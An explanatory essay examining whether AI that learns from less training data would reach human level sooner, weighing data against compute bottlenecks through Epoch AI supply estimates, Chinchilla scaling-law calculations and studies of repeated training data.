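# Would needing less training data bring human-level AI sooner?

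## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Data efficiency is how well a machine-learning system performs for a given amount of training data. Current AI systems are less data-efficient than people, and usually need far more examples to learn the same skill. Some researchers and forecasters conclude that AI would reach human level sooner if it could learn from fewer labelled examples, or from less data of any kind.

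The strongest form of the argument starts from the fact that people learn from little data, which proves that such learning is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026). Machines need a great deal of data, and when the internet lacks the right kind, somebody has to make it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes lawyers writing sample securities filings, consultants writing sample market research, and specialists turning old documents into polished Word files, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, Transformer reports, and some of what they want exists only in engineers'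 heads. A machine that could learn a trade as an apprentice does would not have to wait for most of this data. Patel thinks robots would already be doing useful work everywhere if AI learned as efficiently as people, who can learn to steer a robot arm by remote control within hours.

The idea predates today's chatbots. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) names Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus among the researchers who took the need for large amounts of data as a sign of limits in current techniques.

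Most of this argument is easy to accept, but its last step, from "needs less data" to "arrives sooner", holds only if data is the limiting input, meaning the one whose shortage most slows progress. If chips or research ideas are scarcer, a machine that needs less data may not arrive any earlier. Much also depends on what counts as data and as human-level AI.

### How machines learn from data

Nearly all current AI uses deep learning. Programmers build a network of simple connected units instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is how many it has. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the largest current models have roughly five trillion.

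The oldest way to train such a network is supervised learning. To train a model to tell dogs from cats, people first label a few thousand photographs "dog" or "cat". Given a photograph of a dog, the model might assign "dog" a probability of 0.3. Its error is measured by a score called the loss, where lower is better. A standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. If the model now assigns 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.92. Researchers judge a model by its average loss on examples it did not train on, since it could do well on its training photographs by memorising them.

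Labeling data takes people's time. Self-supervised learning avoids this by hiding part of the data and training the model to fill it in. With text, the model usually predicts what comes next. After "the dog chased the", the right answer is whatever word the author wrote, so any page of text provides many exercises. Language models predict tokens instead of whole words. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average; USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission, gives the example of "unbelievable" broken into "un", "believe" and "able". Researchers often restate the loss on text as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 1.20 per token is a perplexity of about 3.3, so the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens.

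Training a model to predict a vast body of text in this way is called pretraining, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any particular task. Developers then use post-training to shape the model's behavior. They train it partly on examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Dwarkesh Patel calls reinforcement learning a kind of synthetic data generation because developers use computing power to find good examples instead of paying people to write them. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance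 of finding a correct solution, which is one reason developers still buy expert examples first.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens the model processes.

### Fewer labels, fewer examples, or less human data

People who say that AI should "need less data" may mean fewer labels, fewer examples of any kind, or less data made by people. Reducing the need for one of these can increase the need for another.

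Self-supervised pretraining is the clearest case. With it, the number of labels per task has gone down while the number of examples and the amount of human writing have gone up. A developer who starts from a pretrained image model may need only a handful of labelled pictures of dogs and cats, but that model was already trained on an enormous number of unlabelled pictures. Dwarkesh Patel puts the training data of leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, much of it written by people. The same caution applies to few-shot learning, in which a model does a new task after being given a handful of examples. A handful is enough because the model was pretrained on so much data.

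Self-play can remove the need for human data without reducing the number of examples needed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, with no human games or labels. But it played far more chess than any person could in a lifetime, so it was very poor at learning from few examples. A child can learn chess from few games but relies on human sources such as parents, books and stronger players.

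People in the current debate measure data efficiency differently. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures it in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by how much *real-world* data an AI needs to learn a job. An AI that learned accountancy from a few real ledgers and a million invented ones would count as efficient. Patel also counts practice attempts, and would call the same system wasteful. Both measures are reasonable. Forethought's is useful to forecasters concerned about the supply of real-world data, while Patel's helps show whether machines learn as people do.

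More data may also fail to include what an AI system needs to learn. Forethought distinguishes between quantity (more of the same), quality (better demonstrations of a skill already in the dataset) and coverage (skills missing from it altogether). A company might own a million finished financial models in Excel but have no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one. A method that halves the number of finished spreadsheets an AI system needs would not provide that record.

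### A curve from data to performance

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe offer a simple way to make "more efficient" exact. They write *f*(*d*) for the performance a system reaches with an amount of data *d*, and make two assumptions: more data always improves performance, and beyond some point each further piece helps less than the one before. An improvement in data efficiency replaces *f* with a better curve, which can take several forms:

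- *f*(*d* + *c*), with *c* greater than zero. The improvement is like a gift of extra data. It fits transfer learning, where a system carries over what it learned from another dataset, and training on simulated data.
- *f*(*a*·*d*), with *a* greater than one. Each piece of data is worth more, because better sensors collected it or because the system chose the most informative examples to learn from.
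- *f*(*g*(*d*)), with *g*(*d*) greater than *d*. This is the general form, which includes the other two.

Suppose the dog-and-cat program's error rate is 2 divided by the square root of the number of labelled photographs. This is a power law, a pattern that several of the studies Tucker and colleagues review have found. We can compare the original program with one that is given 1,200 extra photographs and one for which each photograph counts as four.

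| Labelled photographs | Original error, *f*(*d*) | With *c* = 1,200 | With *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 400 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 6,400 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.25% |

The learner with *a* = 4 reaches a 10% error rate with 100 photographs, where the original needed 400. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect, meaning the same performance from less data. Given the same 400 photographs, it makes half as many errors as the original. This is the performance effect, meaning more performance from the same data.

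The performance effect usually matters more than the access effect for when human-level AI arrives. Better access lets a small firm do what a large one already does, which may not improve the best system in the world. The exceptions are fields in which nobody has enough data, where better access can produce a capability that no one had. Tucker and colleagues mention ancient languages, which survive only in a limited number of fragments, and robotics, where every hour of practice uses machine time and risks damage.

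The table also shows why the form of the improvement matters. An extra 1,200 photographs help the learner with 100 far more than the one with 6,400, which barely improves. Leading AI developers already have a lot of text and code, so an improvement of this kind would do little for them there, even if it looked impressive in a small experiment. Small differences in error can still matter a lot, though. Cutting the error rate from 2.5% to 1.25% raises the expected number of correct answers before the first mistake from 39 to 79.

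On the curve used here, extra data is worth less to a more efficient learner. Moving from 400 to 500 photographs cuts the original learner's error rate by about 1.1 percentage points, but cuts that of the learner with *a* = 4 by only about half a point, because the efficient learner is already on a flatter part of the curve. A developer with a better method may therefore find extra data less worth paying for. Tucker and colleagues are too quick to write that the value of collecting another piece of data goes up when each piece becomes worth more.

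The model's larger omission, a deliberate one, is the amount of compute each method uses. Tucker and colleagues note in a footnote that some robotics methods save real-world practice by using large amounts of simulated practice, which takes more compute and requires an investment in the simulator. This is a side issue for their subject, the effects of data efficiency on industry and society, but it is nearly the whole question for forecasting human-level AI. Suppose the method with *a* = 4 also takes 20 times as much compute per photograph. A hospital with 400 scans of a rare disease would adopt it at once. A company with more photographs than it can process, and every chip already in use, could train on only a twentieth as many as before. Each photograph would be worth four under the old method, so the company would have the equivalent of a fifth of its old dataset and end up with a worse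 model.

### What "human level" means in late 2026

AI systems now do some difficult intellectual work well but remain weaker than people in other areas, whereas in 2018 they could still be pictured as below human level at nearly everything outside games and a few narrow tests. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that leading systems now do both. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also lists moving a 500,000-line program between programming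 languages in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. Yet the same kinds of system struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems, and Forethought judges them weaker than people at learning new skills from little data and at transferring what they have learned. "Time to human level" therefore now means the time until AI catches up in its weak areas, many of which have little data.

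How many of them must catch up depends on the definition. The most demanding one in common use comes from the research group AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey in which researchers gave this milestone a 50% chance by 2047, but gave the full automation of all *occupations* a 50% chance only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Because changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the forecast by 69 years, such forecasts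 are a poor way to detect the effect of needing less training data.

Genewein and colleagues set a lower standard, the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and note that the first system to meet it will already be superhuman on many of them. A machine might meet either standard without learning efficiently. As Dwarkesh Patel points out, much white-collar work consists of common tasks, and developers can train for these in advance and spread the cost over billions of later uses. That argument doesn't cover work that nobody could have trained for, and "every task" includes a good deal of it.

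Forethought uses a narrower milestone, which it calls AI-human parity. An AI company reaches it when its AIs, without human researchers, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Forethought expects AI to reach this point while still needing much more data than a person to learn a new skill, making up the difference with speed, knowledge and the number of copies. On this view, the automated researchers discover how to match human data efficiency after the milestone. Needing less data could still bring parity sooner, since Forethought thinks a shortage of data might delay the automation of AI research.

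Others define intelligence by learning itself. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of general AI by whether a system can do tasks out of the box or can learn to do them. The best-known definition of the learning kind is from the AI researcher François Chollet, who equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Adopting this definition makes the claim about data nearly true by definition, because data efficiency is a large part of what it measures. Goldfeder and colleagues, who would drop the term "general", also put learning first, but they propose measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, and a system can adapt quickly while using a lot of data. For example, a system that runs ten million simulated attempts overnight adapts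 faster than any apprentice but uses far more examples.

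## Finding out whether data is what limits progress

However human-level AI is defined, a developer needs both enough data and enough compute to build it. With a given method, the developer has to wait for whichever becomes available later. A method that needs less data therefore speeds progress only where data is the limiting input, or where the method also needs less compute.

Suppose that with today's method, developers will have enough data for a very capable system in 2029 but won't have enough chips until 2032 (the years are invented). The table compares three new methods.

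| Method | Enough data | Enough chips | System arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2029 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Less data, same compute | 2027 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Less data, less compute | 2027 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Less data, more compute | 2027 | 2034 | 2032, by today's method |

If today's method would instead not have enough data until 2036, and nothing else changed, a method that needs less data and the same compute would produce the system four years sooner. The method that needs more compute would still produce it two years sooner.

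Real inputs are less rigid than this. Compute can partly replace data, so a shortage of one usually slows progress instead of stopping it. The next section calculates how much compute is needed to make up for a given shortage of data. Research is an input too, and researchers who spend a year looking for a data-efficient method can't spend that year on something else.

### When saving data costs too much compute

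Vladimir Nesov, who writes about trends in AI training, has made the best-known case for the last row of the table. He was answering the argument that a large improvement in data efficiency must be possible because people learn from far less text than language models do. Nesov accepts that such an improvement would probably be a big deal. But he argues that building an AI that can do research on its own might still take so much compute that using the same amount with today's less data-efficient methods would produce a similarly effective researcher. In that case, the new method would not change when such an AI arrives.

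Nesov adds that nobody will be able to rule this out for some time, because he expects text to last. When the largest training runs cost about $100 million, he estimated that the available text, with repetition, would be enough for runs costing up to about $100 billion. He also expects the easiest data-saving methods to come first, such as training on the same text many times. These methods stretch the text but save no compute, since the model still has to process every repeated token. Developers would train on all the real text they have and use these methods to extend it.

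Needing less data usually means needing less compute. If a model of the same size learns as much from half as many tokens, with the same compute per token, training it takes half the compute. That would help whether data or compute is scarce. Nesov's argument shows only that a data saving could be worthless. Whether it is depends on how much extra compute the new method takes and on how long the data lasts.

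### Three kinds of shortage

A developer can have enough data in one of Forethought's three senses and too little in another. It might need more encyclopedia articles (quantity), experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems (quality), or any record of how to operate factory machines (coverage).

Data efficiency helps most when the problem is quantity, because a method that doubles the value of each article is as good as having twice as many articles. It helps less when the problem is quality, because a model that learns faster from mediocre solutions may only become mediocre sooner. When the problem is coverage, no learner can extract a skill that is completely absent from the data, but an efficient one needs fewer new recordings to fill the gap.

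Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. For automating AI research, it is more concerned about whether the data covers the necessary skills. Code is abundant, but little data shows good research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running.

### How long the text will last

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the stock of public text written by people with the growing amount that developers use. The revised version forecasts that models will train on roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence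 interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on, and allows for using it more than once.

In 2022, the group originally forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of such text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Most of the increase therefore came from developers learning to use text that already existed.

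How fast they use it up depends on how they build their models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a developer uses *r* tokens for each parameter, a training run with compute *C* needs about

*D* = √(*C* × *r* / 6)

tokens. For an ordinary model, the *r* that gives the best performance for the compute is about 20. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute but takes more data. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that if only one parameter in 32 is active at a time, the best *r* might be about 240 tokens per active parameter. The table applies the formula to his projections for the largest training runs.

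| Training run | Compute (operations) | Tokens at *r* = 20 | Tokens at *r* = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 2028–2029 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

At *r* = 240, the 2026 run needs more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. It also needs far more than the 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens that the developers of two 2025 models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, reported using. Repeating 40 trillion tokens five times gives 200 trillion, and Nesov cites experiments in which five repetitions worked almost as well as five times as much fresh text. For the 2028–2029 run, he considers repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but doubts that this would work well. His counterargument assumes that data is not an immediate constraint, and his own figures suggest that this would stop being true around 2028–2029.

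Developers may also use more data than the formula gives. A smaller model trained on extra data costs less to run, which matters to a company with many customers. Epoch AI calculated that moderate "overtraining" of this kind would use up the stock by 2027 and extreme overtraining by 2025.

At a constant *r*, the need for tokens grows with the square root of compute, which is still faster than the supply of text grows. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. Chip sales point to slower growth. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI puts the figure for 2023 at roughly sixfold. The largest training runs may not grow at that 2.5-fold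 rate, since companies also use chips for experiments and for serving customers, but if they did, they would need about 1.6 times as many tokens each year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects that the text on the indexed web will grow by only 50% in total by 2030.

This makes text scarcer relative to compute each year, but developers can also train on images, video and audio. Including these, and allowing for uncertainty about quality and repetition, the same analysis estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, so data could limit the largest training runs before 2030 or long after. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that finding enough data might be challenging, but that synthetic data and other media should make it possible.

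### Whether pretraining has already run short

Progress from pretraining seemed to stall in late 2024. Journalists reported that larger runs were no longer improving models enough to be worthwhile, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

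A shortage of good text was the most common explanation. But in May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that the public evidence was equally consistent with more text of reasonable quality bringing little improvement. The difference matters for the claim because a method that makes each token count twice could have made up for a shortage of useful text, but would have helped little if more text would not have helped much.

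A third explanation is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run on the scale that earlier GPT models suggested would have used about half of them for three months, and the company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was also giving comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

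Reinforcement learning then also ran short of data. In May 2025, Redwood Research believed the main limit was the number of useful *environments*, the practice tasks with automatic scoring that models train on. Companies were adding these quickly, and Redwood expected compute to become the limit again soon. Although scoring is automatic, building environments still takes experts. The head of Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise holds the work back. For example, teaching models to resist hidden malicious instructions takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire.

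The best evidence on pretraining itself is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) took the record as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a curve showing that Anthropic's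 loss has been falling too.

I'd expect a developer that was running out of text to show the opposite pattern, with loss falling ever more slowly.

The public web didn't suddenly grow in 2026, so something else must account for the change. One possible explanation comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. On this account, the earlier slowdown had little to do with data. But the research may have included better ways of filtering, repeating or generating data, in which case data was scarce and OpenAI worked around the shortage. The loss record doesn't show which explanation is right. It also covers only code, which is one of the last places a shortage would show.

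Epoch AI noted that the leading companies spent far more on compute than on acquiring data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. That hasn't happened. Transformer reports that companies spend tens of billions of dollars on compute and billions on outside data, although by some guesses 20% of compute goes to generating data, which narrows the gap. Total spending is an imperfect guide to whether data is the bottleneck, because a company may badly need data that nobody is selling.

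### Fields where data is scarce

Text and code were unusually convenient to start with because people had spent decades putting them online for other reasons, and developers could collect them in bulk. Computers can also check programs and mathematical proofs, so developers can use compute to produce more data in these fields. They have a model generate many problems and solutions, then keep only the ones that pass.

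Robotics has no comparable archive. A video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed, and a robot that practices for itself does so in real time. Suppose a company runs 100 robots for 16 hours a day, or 584,000 hours a year. If a skill takes a million hours of practice to learn, the company needs about 20 months. A method that needs a tenth as much practice would cut that to about two months. The case that needing less data would speed up progress is most convincing here, because the robots produce data at a fixed rate. But a company with enough money could get the same result by buying 900 more robots.

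Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that the cars developed through a loop of practice and improvement similar to AlphaZero's. The process has taken decades for the cars, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety and practical concerns limited the speed of each round.

The amount of existing data varies more in biology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could learn from a public database that experimental scientists had built over about five decades. Other questions have no such archive, and the experiments needed to answer them can't be sped up. Transformer gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow aging. A more efficient learner might need one such trial instead of ten, but that saves time only if the ten would have run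 one after another.

For ordinary jobs, the dispute is over how quickly people could record the missing data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience within four months. But Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, the first attempt would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use such recordings. Forethought's arithmetic is sound, but it only measures how much people could record, and Reed doubts whether the recordings would contain what a model needs.

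### What researchers say limits them

In 2022 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed if the previous decade had gone differently. The survey had 738 respondents (a 17% response rate), and each person saw only some of the questions.

| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
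| Half the effort on training datasets | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |

These researchers evidently thought data mattered a great deal, about as much as algorithms. Hardware's small lead means little because the changes aren't the same size. In the hardware question, a dollar buys a quarter as much computing power, while the data question halves the effort. The answers also aren't shares of a total. They add up to 220%, partly because the inputs overlap, as when funding pays for both researchers and hardware.

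The data question gives only indirect evidence for the claim, because it is about a smaller supply of data and the claim is about a smaller need for it. If a new method makes every example count twice, half the data gives the same result as before. But losing half the data changes the result more than making each example count twice. On the error curve from the previous section, a program trained on 400 photographs makes errors 10% of the time. Halving the photographs raises that to about 14%, while making each one count twice lowers it only to about 7%. The question also leaves out any extra compute the better method would need, and it covers a decade when hand-labelled datasets played a larger part than they do now.

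A second survey, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 about their own work. About two thirds of them worked at universities. 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, while about a fifth would buy compute and a similar share would collect or clean data. They had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute.

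Talent ranks first here, although the AI Impacts respondents thought that halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress the least. Both results can be true, because one more good colleague can transform a small project even if a whole field could lose many researchers and still make most of the same discoveries a little later.

Data may well be the limiting input for a university group studying a rare disease or an unusual language, but such groups don't build the most capable general systems. Gelles and colleagues found that the researchers who used the most compute were also the most worried about not having enough of it, and the companies trying to build human-level AI use more than anyone in the survey.

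## Calculating how much compute can stand in for data

A developer that runs short of text can use more compute on the text it has. The simplest way is to train a larger model, which reaches a given loss with fewer tokens. Reducing the number of tokens slightly takes little extra compute, but further reductions soon require a very large amount.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results:

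*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the model's loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, each of which the model sees once.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having too small a model. The exponent α sets how fast this term shrinks as the model grows.
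- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having too little data, and β sets how fast this term shrinks.

Training compute is about 6*ND*, so with a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. The formula gives the best balance between model size and number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, and used about the same compute.

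The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a graph and refitted the formula, which then matched the results much better. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the first fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants for publication had added a further error.

| Constants | *E* | *A* | *B* | α | β |
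|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

With the refit constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is unavoidable, 0.081 comes from the model's limited size, and 0.075 comes from the limited amount of data. An infinitely large model would remove only the 0.081, so there is a limit to how much data a larger model can save.

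### How much data a larger model can save

Suppose a developer has split its compute in the best possible way between parameters and tokens. Swapping 1% of the tokens for 1% more parameters then makes no difference to the loss. The swap lowers the model term by α percent of its value and raises the data term by β percent of its value, so these two changes must cancel:

α × (model term) = β × (data term)

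With the published constants, the model term is therefore 0.28/0.34 = 0.8235 times the data term. Only the ratio matters, so we can set the data term to 1 and the model term to 0.8235, for a total of 1.8235. Suppose the developer now has only half as much data but wants to reach the same loss.

1. The data term rises from 1 to 2^0.28 = 1.2142.
2. The model term has to fall from 0.8235 to 1.8235 − 1.2142 = 0.6093, which means dividing it by 1.3516.
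3. Since the model term shrinks with *N*^0.34, the model needs 1.3516^(1/0.34) = 2.43 times as many parameters.
4. The model has 2.43 times the parameters and processes half the tokens, so it takes 2.43/2 = 1.21 times the compute.

If the developer has one *k*th of its original data, the same steps give

compute multiple = (1/*k*) × [(β/α) / (1 + β/α − *k*^β)]^(1/α)

| Data left | Parameters (published) | Compute (published) | Compute (refit) |
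|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| A quarter | 12 times | 3.1 times | 4.3 times |
| An eighth | 12,300 times | 1,500 times | Impossible |

The last row is so expensive because the developer is close to the limit. Even an infinitely large model can only bring the model term down to zero, so the data term can't rise above 1 + β/α. The most that the developer can divide its data by is therefore

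(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the refit. Three halvings multiply the data term by 1.79, just under the limit of 1.82 with the published constants. Because the margin is so small, the figure of 1,500 is sensitive to small changes in the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants give about 2,000, and with the refit no model is large enough to make up for three halvings.

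Small shortages, though, take little extra compute to offset. Nesov's projection for the largest training run of 2028–2029 implies about 410 trillion tokens for an ordinary model. If the developer had only the 300 trillion in Epoch AI's central estimate, a larger model could make up the difference with 3% to 4% more training compute. The larger model would also need more compute each time somebody used it, and this matters more as the shortage grows. A model trained on a quarter of the data would have 12 times the parameters and take about 12 times the compute to answer the same question.

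### Why the limit applies to one recipe

The constants describe how well models learned from text under one training method in 2022. They change if a new method lets models learn more from each token. Suppose each token becomes worth two, which Tucker and colleagues write as *f*(2*d*). This divides *B* by 2^β, or about 1.21, so the developer needs half as much data at every model size. The formula doesn't limit how far such improvements can go or imply that they require extra compute. The limit of 8.5 applies only to developers who keep the old method and train a larger model.

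The Chinchilla formula may overstate how much compute can stand in for data when a very large model is trained on little text. Such a model can overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and then predicts new text worse. The formula can't represent this, because in it a larger model always does better. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a formula with a separate term for overfitting and tests it on image recognition, a physics simulation and language. Under this formula, any fixed dataset has a model size beyond which the best achievable result gets worse, even with unlimited compute.

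*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found another mismatch between the Chinchilla formula and experiments. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so having less data should raise the loss by the same amount in a small model and a large one. In the paper's experiments, it raised the loss more in the larger models.

The 2022 results include few runs with very little data per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit because the losses were unusually high, and all five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, and a developer that started from that ratio and followed the refit down to a quarter of the data would end up with about 0.3. The first row of the table is therefore well supported, but the second is already at the edge of what anyone had measured when the formula was fitted.

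### Reading the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how well this works. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-size model trained on 178 billion tokens without repeating any text.

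Both models processed the same number of tokens, so they took the same compute. Saving this much data with a larger model would have taken three to four times as much compute. The limit in the previous calculation therefore isn't fundamental, since repeating data is enough to get past it.

Each further pass is worth less than the one before. If *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first, Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the text is worth

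*U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))]

fresh tokens. The number 15 comes from their experiments.

| Total passes | Worth this many passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Under this formula, Nesov's 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens would be worth about 970 trillion fresh tokens, but the developer would pay to process all 1,400 trillion.

Getting the most out of a small dataset takes far more compute. For a single pass through 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues achieved less than half that model's loss by training a larger one for more passes, but their best result took around 7,000 times as much compute.

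Their formula also has a gap, since it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and compared each result with what the Chinchilla formula would predict if every repeated token were new. The real loss was higher, and the difference grew faster than the number of repeats. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the loss:

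*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

Here *P* is a constant that depends on the training method. Repetition starts to make the model worse when another pass adds more to this penalty than it takes off the data term. The safe number of passes varies because the penalty depends on how large the model is compared with the dataset.

This changes how a developer should use its compute. Suppose it has 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. If it used the Chinchilla formula and counted repeats as new text, it would train a model with 700 million parameters for ten passes. If it used Lovelace and colleagues' formula, it would train one with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one (lower is better).

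Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in Muennighoff and colleagues' base formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted those constants to Hoffmann and colleagues' results, although their own runs used different software and split text into tokens differently. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the base formula to those runs, the disagreement disappeared.

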